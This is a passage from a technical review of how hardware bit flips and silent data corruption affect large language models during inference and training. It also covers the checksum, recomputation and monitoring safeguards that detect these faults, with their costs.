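The file also contained program code, names and settings, and the weights made up only about a tenth of it. Nearly all the bits in a large language model are weights, so the 21% figure does not apply to such models.

After each layer, the accelerator divides the sums by a scale to bring them back into the 8-bit range. In Gongye and Fei's example, flipping the highest bit of a scale changes it from 134 (10000110) to 6 (00000110). The results become about 22 times too large, and most of them end up at the largest or smallest value the format allows. In ResNet-18, a larger image classifier, flipping the highest bit of a layer's scale reduced the model's accuracy to that of random guessing for more than half of the layers.

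A language model with 7 billion 8-bit weights and one FP16 scale for every 128 of them has about 55 million scales, which take up 1.5% of its bits. If a flip in the highest exponent bit changes a scale from 0.004 to 262, a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768, and the other weights in its group grow by the same factor. Only about one bit in 1,040 is the highest exponent bit of a scale, whereas in a bfloat16 model one bit in 16 is the highest exponent bit of a weight. Quantization therefore makes the most dangerous bits much rarer, but each of them can damage 128 weights at once. Sun and colleagues tested the integer weights, so their near-perfect result doesn't cover the scales.

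### Mixtures of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called the router chooses which experts process each token. A corrupted weight in an expert has no effect while the router sends tokens to other experts. This should make such models more resilient to faults in weights, but the measurements are mixed.

Huang, Di and Li compared Phi-3.5-mini with a mixture-of-experts model from the same series. Corrupting a weight while the model processed the prompt lowered Phi-3.5-mini's score by 1.4 percentage points on the science test and 2.3 on the yes/no questions. The mixture-of-experts model's scores fell by 0.7 and 1.5 points. Neither model was consistently better when the faults were in activations.

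Sun and colleagues found that a mixture-of-experts version of Llama 3.2 was slightly more vulnerable than the ordinary model on multiple-choice tasks, but less vulnerable when generating text. Their model uses two of eight experts for each token, so about a quarter of the tokens in a prompt might pass through a faulty expert. Attention then spreads the error to other tokens and can change which experts they use in later layers. During generation, the model processes one new token at a time, and most of these tokens don't pass through the faulty expert.

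This explanation is plausible, but it would also apply to Huang, Di and Li's multiple-choice tests, which gave the opposite result. The two groups used different models, number formats and numbers of flipped bits, and neither tested enough mixture-of-experts models to settle the question.

Both groups agree that the router is a weak point. When Sun and colleagues corrupted router weights during translation, the choice of experts changed in 78.6% of runs, and at least one output token changed in 47.4% of those, or about 37% of all runs. Average translation quality fell by only about 2%, so many of the changes were harmless. A random fault will rarely hit a router, because routers are small, with less than 0.1% of the parameters in the model that Huang, Di and Li tested.

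### Multi-step reasoning

Sun and colleagues also tested whether models tolerate faults better when they write out their reasoning before answering. They gave Qwen2.5 and Falcon3 the same maths problems with and without an instruction to output only the final number. Single faults in activations during the written reasoning barely changed accuracy. The models could often recover from a wrong token, whereas a direct answer leaves no room for recovery. Corrupted weights also affect the final answer, so they reduced accuracy to about 90% of normal even with reasoning, but the models still did better than when they answered directly.

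A model may not recover from a corrupted value. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that on healthy hardware, small rounding differences in early tokens can lead reasoning models into different chains of thought and affect their accuracy. A hardware error of the same size could have the same effect if two candidate tokens had almost equal scores.

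The comparison by Sun and colleagues also uses one fault per answer, whatever its length. Generating 500 tokens of reasoning takes roughly 100 times as long as generating a five-token answer, so a one-off computation fault is about 100 times as likely in that time. Written reasoning reduces the overall risk from such faults only if each fault is less than about a hundredth as likely to spoil the answer.

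## What does corruption do to a model in training?

In training, unlike in a deployed model, activations help determine how the weights change, so a corrupted activation can leave a lasting error in the weights. Training can recover, because each later step adjusts the weights again on new text. The outcome depends on where the error occurs, how large it is and how often it recurs.

### How one wrong number reaches the weights

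Most of a training step consists of matrix products. In the forward pass, a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W to get y = Wx. In the backward pass, the layer receives δ, the gradient of the loss with respect to y, and computes two more products:

gradient of W = δxᵀ

gradient of x = Wᵀδ

The optimizer uses the gradient of W to change this layer's weights, and the gradient of x goes back to the previous layer. If the input is x = (2, 1) and the gradient at the output is δ = (0.1, −0.2), the gradient of W has the rows (0.2, 0.1) and (−0.4, −0.2).

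An error in one entry of δxᵀ gives only one weight a wrong gradient. If the hardware changes the 2 in x to 200, the whole first column of the gradient becomes 100 times too large. The output y is also wrong, which disturbs the later layers and their gradients. If the 0.1 in δ becomes 10, the first row of the gradient is wrong, and so is Wᵀδ, which carries the error back to all earlier layers. In a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, one wrong activation can corrupt thousands of weight gradients in a single matrix.

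The workers then average their gradients. With 1,000 workers, an error of 0.5 on one of them shrinks to 0.0005, but an error of 10²⁰ shrinks only to 10¹⁷, and a NaN on one worker makes the whole average NaN. Since every worker applies the same wrong average, all copies of the model remain identical, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

### What clipping and Adam do with a corrupted gradient

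Most training programs clip the gradient before updating the weights. They compute its norm ‖g‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the norm exceeds a limit τ, often 1, they multiply every entry by τ/‖g‖. Suppose τ is 1, the correct norm is 0.5, and an error changes one entry to 1,000. The norm is now about 1,000, so clipping multiplies every entry by about 0.001. The wrong entry shrinks to about 1, but the correct entries also shrink to about a thousandth of their size, and the model learns almost nothing from that batch.

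The Adam optimizer then updates its two running averages, m and v, and the weight w. With the settings in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, and leaving out minor terms, the rules are

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

w ← w − ηm/√v,

where η is the learning rate. Suppose a weight's gradient has been 0.01 for a long time. Then m and √v are both 0.01, and each update moves the weight by η. One corrupted gradient of 1 raises m to 0.109 and √v to 0.033, so the weight moves by 3.3η. The error remains in m for several dozen steps and moves the weight by about 30η in total.

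The error remains in v much longer than in m. After 50 steps, m is almost back to normal, but √v is still about three times too large, so the weight's updates are only a third of their proper size. They take about 1,200 steps to return to half their proper size. A larger error would not make the first update much larger, because it would raise m and √v in the same proportion.

This protection fails for extreme values. When clipping was switched off in these experiments, a corrupted gradient made v infinite. Dividing by infinity gives zero, so the optimizer stopped changing the affected weights and training stalled.

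Clipping prevents this, but it can fail if the norm overflows. In FP32, the square of any number above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ is infinite, so the norm can be infinite even if every gradient is finite. The factor τ/‖g‖ is then zero, and clipping sets every finite gradient to zero, including the contributions of the healthy workers. The optimizer still moves the weights, but only in the direction already stored in m. If one of the gradients is itself infinite, multiplying it by zero gives NaN, which makes that weight NaN too.

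A checkpoint saves the weights together with Adam's moment estimates, m and v, so restarting from a checkpoint saved after a harmful error restores the damage too. Engineers have to go back to a checkpoint from before the first harmful error, and the loss may not show when that error occurred.

### Training on defective machines

Ma and colleagues studied real hardware errors by training models on machines that produced them. A cloud provider gave them 15 servers, or nodes, that had failed its tests because of silent corruption. They paired each one with a healthy node and trained the same model on both, using a compiler that fixes the order of all operations, so any difference between the two came from the hardware.

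Errors accumulate during training, so the researchers corrected the defective node at different points to measure the effects separately:

| What they compared | What they corrected on the defective node | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Results of each attention block and FFN | Every block's results, in both passes | Up to 2.9% of values wrong |
| The gradient of a whole step | The weights, after each step | Difference of at most 5.1% of the gradient's norm |
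| Training over many steps | Nothing | Almost the same loss, but different weights |

Error rates varied widely between nodes. In the forward pass of attention, 2.9% of the values from one node were wrong, compared with fewer than one in ten billion from another. Errors often came in bursts, separated by long periods without any. On all nine nodes that had errors in the forward pass, attention results were wrong more often than FFN results.

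On one node, values in the backward pass differed from the correct ones by a factor of almost 10¹³. A ratio this large can come from a small, possibly harmless error if the correct value is close to zero, as when 10⁻¹⁵ becomes 0.01. In a separate run, the error in the same node's whole gradient never exceeded 1.7% of the gradient's norm.

When the researchers stopped correcting the defective nodes, the training loss stayed almost the same as on healthy hardware, but the weights drifted away from those of the healthy copy. One node made no errors for the first 450 steps, and then its weights drifted quickly. The drift was about as fast on most nodes, even though some made errors millions of times more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors only trigger the drift, and that the shape of the loss surface determines its speed. Drift alone is therefore weak evidence of damage,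 since two healthy runs with a tiny difference in rounding would probably drift apart too.

A better test is what the finished models can do. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a language model that others had already trained, on sets of multiple-choice questions. The table shows test accuracy for three of them:

| Where the model was fine-tuned | CosmosQA | MathQA | OpenbookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
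| Healthy node | 90.8% | 37.2% | 83.8% |
| Healthy node, data in a different order | 89.5% | 38.8% | 86.3% |
| Defective nodes except node 6 | 89.7–90.8% | 34.5–38.6% | 83.4–87.1% |
| Defective node 6 | 0% | 36.9% | 84.7% |

Changing the order of the data, which engineers choose arbitrarily in every run, altered 6.7% of the answers on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension test. On every defective node except node 6, silent corruption altered fewer answers than that, at most 6.2%.

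The loss spiked on several nodes during training on CosmosQA, but most of the runs recovered. The exception was node 6, where the loss spiked near the end and the finished model answered no questions correctly. The same node produced normal models for the other two tasks, so a defective machine can ruin one training job and complete others normally.

These results may understate the danger, because comparing values slowed the machines down and made errors rarer. One node hardly ever made an error when the researchers compared every block, but its gradient was wrong at every step when they compared only once per step. The results may overstate the danger in another way, because the whole model ran on a defective node and no healthy workers diluted its errors.

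### Which errors change the loss

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* uses deliberate bit flips in the inputs of matrix products to test which kinds of error are dangerous. Real defects don't allow this test because nobody can control when and where they occur. The researchers trained a 60-million-parameter model for 1,000 steps on one GPU, in bfloat16, and injected faults in one step out of ten.

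Flipping the sign bit, a mantissa bit, or one of the three lowest exponent bits had no measurable effect on the final loss. Flipping either of the next two exponent bits, in positions 10 and 11, raised the loss, and flipping any of the three highest produced NaNs. Flipping bit 10 multiplies or divides a number by 256, so in this test only errors of at least that size mattered.

The researchers then injected faults into one kernel at a time. Faults in the forward pass caused spikes in the loss that disappeared at once, and had almost no effect on the final loss. Faults in the backward pass did far more harm. The gradient norm, normally about 2, rose to between 100 and 10¹⁹ in some of those runs and to infinity in others. Moving the fault to a different processor on the GPU made no difference. In every run, including those with a normal loss, the final weights differed from those of the fault-free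 run.

In experiments by Tyagi and colleagues, errors in the backward pass had little effect when they occurred in the weight gradients (δxᵀ), but were among the most harmful when they occurred in the gradients passed back to earlier layers (Wᵀδ). They attribute the difference to Adam's running average, which smooths out a wrong weight gradient, and to averaging across N GPUs, which divides the error by N.

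These reasons are incomplete, because averaging across workers and smoothing by Adam also apply to errors in Wᵀδ. The number of affected weights probably matters more. A wrong entry in δxᵀ affects one weight, whereas a wrong entry in Wᵀδ can affect every earlier layer.

The two studies' results differ on how harmful errors in the forward pass are. Tyagi and colleagues found errors in its outputs about as harmful as errors in Wᵀδ, with crashes in roughly 60% of runs at comparable fault rates. They corrupted neighbouring outputs together, in patterns taken from simulated chip defects, whereas the other study flipped a single bit in the inputs. This may explain why the results differ, but no experiment has tested both kinds of error on the same model.

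### Errors that fade and errors that last

An error that makes the loss jump is not necessarily the one that does lasting damage. *TrainSDC* compares the two effects by measuring how far the loss of a faulty run, L_fault, rises above that of a clean run, L_clean:

largest change = the maximum of L_fault(t) − L_clean(t) over all steps t from the first fault onwards

final change = L_fault(T) − L_clean(T), where T is the last step

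The researchers divided both numbers by the largest difference they had seen between clean runs, so a result above 1 means more than normal variation. They used two small models, with 124 and 135 million parameters. In each corrupted run, they chose one component in one layer and, in 1% of the steps, flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers that component had computed.

Faults in values and in the feed-forward network caused large jumps in the loss, but most of the effect faded during later training. Faults in queries and keys caused only small jumps but left the largest final changes. Faults in normalization outputs also left large final changes.

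A wrong query or key barely changes the loss because the softmax keeps the attention output at a normal size, as it does in a deployed model. But that output is an average of the wrong tokens, and the backward pass adjusts the weights as if it were correct. A large error in a value vector or FFN output makes the loss jump, and according to *TrainSDC*, normalization and the following fault-free steps then gradually remove the disturbance. Gradient clipping may also help because it limits the update from a step with an enormous gradient, but it leaves the normal-sized gradient from a query error unchanged.

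This finding matters for real hardware because the defective nodes that Ma and colleagues studied made more errors in attention than in the FFN. But they did not measure queries and keys separately from values, so their results can't show how many of those errors were of the lasting kind.

The runs with faults lasted only about 800 to 950 steps, so 1% of the steps means eight to ten faulty ones, and "final" means at most a few hundred steps later. A longer run might also erase the query and key errors. The pattern persisted when the researchers chose an earlier layer, corrupted 1% of each tensor or injected faults in only 0.1% of the steps, but they ran all these checks on the same 135-million-parameter model.

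### Why small gradients tend to grow

In the backward pass, which component was corrupted mattered much less. Corrupting most of the gradients that *TrainSDC* tested caused similarly large changes in the loss, and the size of the gradients mattered more. Flipping exponent bit j of a bfloat16 gradient multiplies it by 2^(2^j) if the bit is 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit is 1, as long as the result is finite. Small numbers have small exponent fields, which contain more zeros in the high positions, so a flip is more likely to amplify them.

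For example, a gradient of 10⁻⁶ has the exponent field 01101011, and one of 10⁻³ has 01110101. Bit 4, the fifth from the right, is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Flipping it multiplies 10⁻⁶ by 65,536, giving about 0.066, but divides 10⁻³ by the same factor, giving about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. The highest bit is 0 in every number with magnitude below 2, so flipping it enormously amplifies nearly all gradients.

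The rule is only a tendency. Bit 3 is 1 in the smaller of these two gradients and 0 in the larger, so flipping it has the opposite effect.

An error that amplifies a gradient is much worse than one that shrinks it. If an error reduces a gradient to zero, the weight misses one contribution, and the next step will probably supply a similar one. An amplified gradient can dominate the update for the whole model.

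To test this explanation, the researchers multiplied all gradients by a power of two during the backward pass and divided by it again before the update. Without errors, this leaves the update unchanged, but the gradients have larger exponents while errors can occur. They tried nine powers on two larger models and predicted the damage for each from the exponent bits alone. On Qwen3-0.6B, the predicted and measured damage rankings agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.87. On Llama 3.2-1B, the correlation was weaker, at 0.65, and a random ranking would match at least this well about 7% of the time.

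### How runs end in different number formats

Tyagi and colleagues used LLM-PRISM to follow recurring defects over 7,664 complete training runs of their two GPT-2 models. Each run used 16 GPUs, one of which was faulty. They used FP16, bfloat16 and FP8, a format with only eight bits per number. The table shows how the runs of the smaller model ended:

| Format | Perplexity within 1% of normal | Perplexity changed | Crashed |
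|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues call FP8 the most resilient format and FP16 the least, because almost all the FP8 models that finished training were as good as normal. However, FP8 runs crashed most often. Which format is better depends on how much harm each outcome does. A crash wastes time, but engineers notice it, whereas a model with higher perplexity may go into service.

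They argue that bfloat16 limits the damage because its exponent has more bits than that of FP16. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that exponent flips can have a far larger effect in bfloat16 than in FP16. A more likely reason is that errors in bfloat16 are often large enough to end the run, so fewer damaged models finish training. FP16 runs crashed less often than bfloat16 runs, and FP16 was also more robust in Sun and colleagues' tests of deployed models.

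Damaged runs behaved in four ways. In the mildest, the loss occasionally became NaN, the training software skipped those steps, and the loss returned to normal. In the second, NaNs were so frequent that the software skipped too many steps for the model to keep learning, and the loss rose. In the third, no NaNs appeared, but the loss settled above its normal level. In the fourth, the loss looked normal while small errors in the backward pass gradually moved the weights away from those of a healthy run. The last two patterns did not occur in FP8.

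Models trained with faults scored lower than fault-free ones on two language tasks, even when their loss had recovered or had never changed. The researchers tested 355-million-parameter models on filling gaps in children's books and working out what a pronoun refers to. Some caution is warranted, because Ma and colleagues found that reordering the data on healthy hardware also changed accuracy by one to three percentage points.

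### Does training absorb hardware noise?

According to Tyagi and colleagues, many people expect training to tolerate hardware errors because it is random anyway. Each batch gives a slightly different gradient, clipping limits the largest ones, and billions of other updates dilute any single mistake. For rare errors, the experiments support this expectation. The table compares Tyagi and colleagues' runs, in which the affected layer and bits varied, with the 60-million-parameter model, in which every fault hit the same high exponent bit of one sensitive kernel in the backward pass:

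| Share of steps with an error | GPT-2 models, varying errors | 60-million-parameter model, final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Perplexity 28.54 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | No measurable change | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | No measurable change | 4.33 |
| 1 in 20 | Some models clearly worse | Not tested |
| 1 in 10 | Not reported separately | 4.77 |
| Every step | Median 28.58, worst 5% above 192 (FP16) | 7.38 |

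When GPT-2 was trained with an error at every step, a typical run suffered almost no damage, but one in twenty ended with a perplexity at least 6.7 times the normal value, so the average outcome is a poor guide to the risk. Most errors change bits that hardly matter, but a defect that repeatedly corrupts a high exponent bit in the backward pass can do serious harm at much lower error rates.

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* measures the cost of such a defect over 10,000 steps. A fault began about once every 100 steps, lasted one to five steps and hit one of the two most sensitive kernels:

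| Model size | Final loss without faults | Final loss with faults |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million parameters | 3.50 | 3.61 |
| 350 million parameters | 3.25 | 3.37 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 3.26 | 3.34 |

The faulty runs took 3,000 to 4,000 more steps than the healthy ones to reach the same loss. With about 100 faults per run, each fault set training back 30 to 40 steps on average. Such a defect would waste roughly a third of the computation while it stayed in the cluster, without stopping the job.

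The damage depends on how many numbers are corrupted at a time as well as how often corruption occurs. *TrainSDC* trained Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B from random weights and injected faults in nearly every step. With ten wrong numbers each time, the final loss rose by 0.017 and 0.023 respectively, raising perplexity by about 2%. With 100,000 wrong numbers each time, both runs diverged.

In Tyagi and colleagues' experiments, defects that appeared early in training did more damage than later ones, probably because the model was still changing quickly and the defect had more steps to affect it. But a late error can be worse if it causes a spike, as happened on Ma and colleagues' node 6, because training may end before the model recovers.

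These fault rates apply to a GPU that is already defective, so they can't be compared directly with the number of incidents in a fleet. At ByteDance, the time until a faulty GPU made its next error ranged from seconds to days. If a training step takes ten seconds, one error a day affects about one step in 8,600, which is probably too few to harm training. One error a minute affects one step in six, which is well within the harmful range. Error rates at ByteDance typically rose after a GPU began to fail, so a defect that is harmless at first may become harmful.

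The models and runs behind these results are also far smaller than those in production:

| Study | Models | Training observed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Similar to Llama 3 8B; Mistral 7B | A few thousand steps | One node per run |
| *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* | 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters | 1,000 to 10,000 steps | 1 GPU |
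| Tyagi and colleagues | 124 and 355 million parameters | Complete runs on one dataset | 16 GPUs |
| *TrainSDC* | 124 million to about 1 billion parameters | About 800 to 950 steps | 6 GPUs for the two larger models |

Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Failure Behavior of Large Language Model Training Workloads*, injected transient faults into forward computations, gradients and the optimizer state. According to Tyagi and colleagues, the experiments comprised more than 300,000 runs and took over 5,000 hours of computing, an average of about one minute per run. Researchers can use runs this short to find which faults crash a job or disturb the next few steps, but not to detect damage that builds up over thousands of steps, however many runs they do.

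The effect of cluster size on these results is also unclear. With 10,000 workers instead of 16, averaging would dilute a moderate error far more, so one defective GPU might do less harm than in these experiments. But a NaN or an infinite gradient norm would still spoil the step for every worker, and a larger cluster would contain more defective GPUs at any one time.

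## Which safeguards catch corrupted values, and at what cost?

The training loss can look normal while a defective GPU damages the model, so operators need other ways to notice errors. They can check a result with extra arithmetic, compute it twice, or watch for abnormal values. The first two methods can detect even small errors but require extra computation. Watching for abnormal values usually requires less, but it misses errors that stay within the normal range.

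### Checking a matrix product by its sums

A checksum test computes the row or column sums of a matrix product in a second way. Take this product of two matrices, A and B:

[[1, 2], [3, 4]] × [[5, 6], [7, 8]] = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The rows of B add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying A by these two sums gives the row sums that the product should have:

1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41

3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

In the same way, the columns of A add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying these sums by B gives 62 and 72, the column sums of the product. If the hardware returns 58 instead of 50, the second row adds up to 101 instead of 93, and the second column to 80 instead of 72. Both are 8 too high, so the wrong number is where that row and column cross, and subtracting 8 corrects it.

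Errors can cancel out in a checksum. If a fault adds 8 to one number and subtracts 8 from the next number in the same row, the row sum stays the same and only the column sums change. A checksum test also can't detect a wrong input, because the result and the checksum are both computed from it.

The test needs little arithmetic. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, and checking the row sums takes about 4n², which adds about 0.05% when n = 4,096. The actual slowdown is larger, partly because the GPU has to save data for later verification. The test also works only for linear operations. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* notes that similar rules for nonlinear operations are difficult or impossible to find.

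### Why rounding causes false alarms

On a healthy GPU, the two ways of computing a sum rarely agree exactly, because rounding affects them differently. Suppose a row of the product has 1,000 numbers near 3.14. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.016 apart there, so rounding changes each number by up to 0.008. These changes partly cancel, typically leaving an error of about 0.14 in the row sum. A fault that changes one number by 0.1 would not stand out from this error, and an alarm limit low enough to catch it would cause frequent false alarms on healthy GPUs.

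AEGIS, ByteDance's detector, avoids most of this noise. Tensor cores add up products in FP32 and then round each result to bfloat16, and AEGIS computes the row sums before that rounding. FP32 numbers are 65,536 times closer together than bfloat16 numbers. Lei and colleagues injected errors as large as the difference that healthy hardware typically produces between the two FP32 sums, and the test detected nearly all of them. When they computed the sums from rounded outputs instead, errors had to be about 10,000 times larger to be detected at a similar rate. In production, sums of rounded outputs never located a fault.

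Ma and colleagues had earlier tried checksum tests on their defective nodes, mostly without success. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* suggests this was because the defects lay outside the matrix units, but rounding noise could also have hidden them.

### How AEGIS confirms an alarm

A large difference between the sums is only a reason for suspicion. AEGIS confirms it by repeating part of the computation:

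1. It saves the row of A with the largest difference and the matching row of the output. The weights in B usually stay in memory anyway.
2. It waits until a GPU is idle, for example because the next pipeline stage needs data from another machine.
3. It multiplies the saved row by B again and compares the new result with the saved one bit by bit.
4. If the bits differ, it reports an incident. Otherwise, it treats the alarm as rounding noise.

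AEGIS adapts its alarm limit to the job. It raises the limit after an alarm, for example by doubling it, and lowers it again after a period without alarms.

Attention needs a different check, because the softmax lies between its matrix products. In the backward pass, the gradient of the values is V_grad = Pᵀ × O_grad, where P contains the attention shares and O_grad is the gradient of the attention output. Each token's shares add up to one, so both gradients must have the same total over all tokens. Suppose two tokens have shares of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), and their output gradients are 2 and 1. The value gradients are then

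0.7 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.8

0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.2

and both totals are 3. If an error changes the share of 0.7 to 0.9, the value gradients add up to 3.4 and the check fails. If a query was already wrong when attention received it, however, the shares still add up to one. Another check has to catch that error.

AEGIS also uses computations that training repeats anyway. To save memory, training programs often discard activations after the forward pass and recompute them in the backward pass. AEGIS reduces each result to a short fingerprint and reports any difference between the two. This method found most of the incidents at ByteDance, partly because it also covers operations such as normalization.

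The fingerprint combines all the numbers with XOR, which sets each bit of the result to 1 if an odd number of the inputs have a 1 in that position. This takes little compute, but two changes in the same bit position cancel out. Errors from the simulated tensor core that always corrupted the same bit could therefore go undetected whenever it corrupted an even number of values.

To save more time, AEGIS fingerprints only the last result in a chain of repeated operations. This can miss earlier errors, although Lei and colleagues argue that any earlier error must change the last result. Rounding or a nonlinear function can mask an error along the way, and the backward pass may still use the wrong intermediate value.

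### What AEGIS costs and what it finds

AEGIS slowed training by an average of 1.61% when it ran checksum tests on every covered operation using row sums, and by 2.35% when it also used column sums for the weight gradients. These measurements come from runs on up to 1,024 GPUs. In production jobs on around 10,000 GPUs, sampling reduced the overhead to 0.86%.

Over 35 million GPU-hours, an overhead of 0.86% is about 301,000 GPU-hours, or 16,700 for each of the 18 incidents. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs does that much work in about 1.7 hours. The overhead is worthwhile if an undetected incident would, on average, do more harm than losing that much computing time, including any damage to the finished model. Nobody has measured the average harm, and many incidents may be harmless.

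Lei and colleagues also tested AEGIS on eight machines that had previously corrupted data, running a training job ten times on each. AEGIS found all eight, while the vendor's diagnostics found two. No single method within AEGIS found all eight, so it needed to combine checksum tests with repeated computations.

The comparison is biased against the diagnostics because all eight machines had passed strict stress tests before they entered the cluster. For example, if stress tests catch 70 of 100 defective machines, only 30 reach production. If similar tests then find a quarter of those 30, they have found more than three quarters of the original 100 in total. AEGIS itself had also identified at least one of the eight machines, which biases the comparison in its favour. The test shows that AEGIS finds defects that screening misses, but not that it could replace screening.

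AEGIS issues warnings as well as confirmed reports. It compares the checksum differences of GPUs doing the same operation and warns if one GPU's difference is, for example, a million times the 90th percentile. Of 21 warnings in production, 11 came from GPUs with reproducible faults. Three others came from different GPUs early in training, when unusual values are more common, and were probably false.

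### Computing everything twice

Dual modular redundancy (DMR) runs every operation twice and compares the results, so engineers don't have to choose which operations to check. It also works for nonlinear operations and needs no alarm limit, but it doubles the computation.

*SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduces the overhead of repeating computations in two ways. Like AEGIS, it uses the activations that training already computes twice. It then runs the remaining second computations while the GPU's arithmetic units would otherwise wait for data from other devices. The inputs have to stay in memory until then, so if memory runs short, it repeats the quickest operations immediately instead.

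On up to 32 H200 GPUs, SpareTrain's throughput was 3 to 14% lower than that of unprotected training and 12 to 35% higher than that of plain duplication. These figures imply that plain duplication lengthened training by at most about 57% rather than doubling it, probably because it doubles the arithmetic but not the time GPUs spend communicating or waiting.

Running a computation twice and comparing the results can miss silent data corruption (SDC), although Park and colleagues claim "complete SDC detection" for this method. If the GPU sends the same numbers to the same broken multiplier in both runs, it may get the same wrong product. The comparison also can't detect weights that were wrong before either run began.

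AEGIS has a similar weakness, since it confirms every incident by comparing two results. A defect that always makes the same error would be harder to confirm this way, which may partly explain why all the defects AEGIS found at ByteDance were erratic. Stress tests with known answers are better suited to consistent defects. Running the second computation on another GPU would also help, but would require moving data between the two GPUs.

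### Protecting queries, keys and gradients

*TrainSDC* fully recomputes only the queries and keys of attention, where its experiments found lasting damage that other signals hardly reveal. It computes them twice in every layer, including the steps that normalize them and encode each token's position, and compares the two results using two fingerprints. One is a plain XOR, and the other mixes in each number's position so that errors in different places are less likely to cancel.

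For the rest of the forward pass, the safeguard measures the root mean square of the residual stream before and after a layer adds its terms, and compares the growth with that on the other GPUs. If the growth is 5% on five GPUs but 60% on the sixth, the sixth has probably made an error. The alarm limit has to allow for some variation, because the GPUs process different text.

When either check raises an alarm, the program discards the step's gradients and recomputes them before it updates the weights. In complete training runs, the two checks caught 43% of forward faults on Llama 3.2-1B and 41% on Qwen3-0.6B when each fault corrupted ten numbers. When each fault corrupted 100,000 numbers, they caught 86% and 78%, respectively. They raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps.

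The safeguards caught every fault in the queries and keys but missed many in the scores and shares that attention computes from them. Faults in the scores and shares made up 231 of the 797 missed faults, and the number missed was the same at every fault size. The missed faults did little harm in these runs, since the final loss stayed close to that of fault-free training.

*TrainSDC* makes errors in the backward pass less harmful instead of detecting them. It applies the power-of-two scaling from its earlier experiments, with a factor of 2¹⁵, so that bit flips are less likely to amplify a gradient. For the gradient of 10⁻⁶ in the earlier example, the exponent field becomes 01111010, and flipping its fifth bit from the right now divides the gradient by 65,536 instead of multiplying it. The highest exponent bit is still 0, so flipping it still amplifies the gradient.

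Scaling adds little overhead and provides most of the benefit when faults are small. With ten wrong numbers per fault, scaling alone reduced the rise in Llama's final loss from 0.017 to 0.0003, and in Qwen's from 0.023 to 0.001. With 100,000 wrong numbers per fault, infinite values appeared and scaling alone was not enough.

The best factor can change as gradients change. On saved checkpoints of another model, Pythia-1B, a factor of 2¹⁵ remained suitable from step 4,000 to step 78,000, and 2¹³ was suitable from then until training ended at step 143,000.

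### Watching the size of updates

The monitor proposed in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* looks mainly at how much the optimizer changes the weights, with the gradient norm as a second signal. At each step, it computes the root mean square of the update in every group of weights and records the largest, R. It raises an alarm if

|change in R| > μ / (α × √J),

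where μ is the average change in R during the warm-up phase, J is the increase in the gradient norm since the last step, and α sets the sensitivity. With the chosen α of 0.05, a jump of 1 in the gradient norm gives a limit of 20μ, and a jump of 100 gives a limit of 2μ. A large jump in the gradients thus makes the monitor more sensitive. An infinite or NaN gradient norm always causes an alarm.

The program then repeats the step. If the update was large for a legitimate reason, the repeated step should give the same value. If a fault caused the large update, the value will probably change, and the program uses the new result. This method kept the final loss at its fault-free value in models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and slowed training by about 1% or less. This setting produced no false alarms in fault-free training.

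However, the researchers injected faults into the two most sensitive kernels, at bit positions that cause large errors, which are the easiest for the monitor to detect. The monitor is unlikely to detect small errors that gradually move the weights. The researchers also used a single GPU and injected no faults while it repeated a step, but on a real defective GPU, the second attempt could fail too.

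Lei and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 2.5 team uses numerical analysis and reruns to identify suspected corruption. They say such approaches often add too much overhead or miss too many errors, but give no figures for Gemini.

### What NaN checks miss

Many training programs already check whether the loss is infinite or NaN. If it is, they skip the update and halve the loss scale, a factor that keeps small gradients from being rounded to zero. Tyagi and colleagues compared training runs with and without this check while a simulated defect corrupted one GPU.

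In FP16, the check turned many crashes into temporary spikes. Without it, crashes were the most common bad outcome when at least 5% of steps had an error. In bfloat16, it reduced both crashes and the damage to models that finished training. In FP8, it mainly prevented crashes, since models that finished were almost always undamaged.

The check can't detect errors that remain finite. Among FP16 runs that did not diverge, perplexity rose by up to about 600%. The check made such large increases less common but did not eliminate them. It also could not detect runs in which the loss settled above normal or the weights drifted while the loss looked normal, because neither problem produced NaNs.

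This check would also have missed most of the incidents at ByteDance, because they caused no visible failure. If a NaN first appears in the backward pass, that step's loss has already been checked, so the program has to check the gradients as well.

### Several training safeguards under the same faults

*TrainSDC* compares its method with several others on the same two models, with faults in nearly every step. The comparison includes ATTNChecker, a checksum test for attention, and LLMFT, a fault detector that Yu and colleagues trained on signals from training runs. The first number in each cell is for Llama 3.2-1B and the second for Qwen3-0.6B:

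| Safeguard | Slowdown | Rise in final loss, 10 wrong numbers per fault | Rise in final loss, 100,000 wrong numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.017 / 0.023 | Both runs diverged |
| Loss-spike monitor | Almost none | 0.017 / 0.022 | 0.115 / 0.125 |
| NaN and infinity check | Almost none | 0.017 / 0.023 | 0.118 / 0.127 |
| ATTNChecker | 7.7% / 36.7% | 0.018 / 0.021 | 0.107 / 0.126 |
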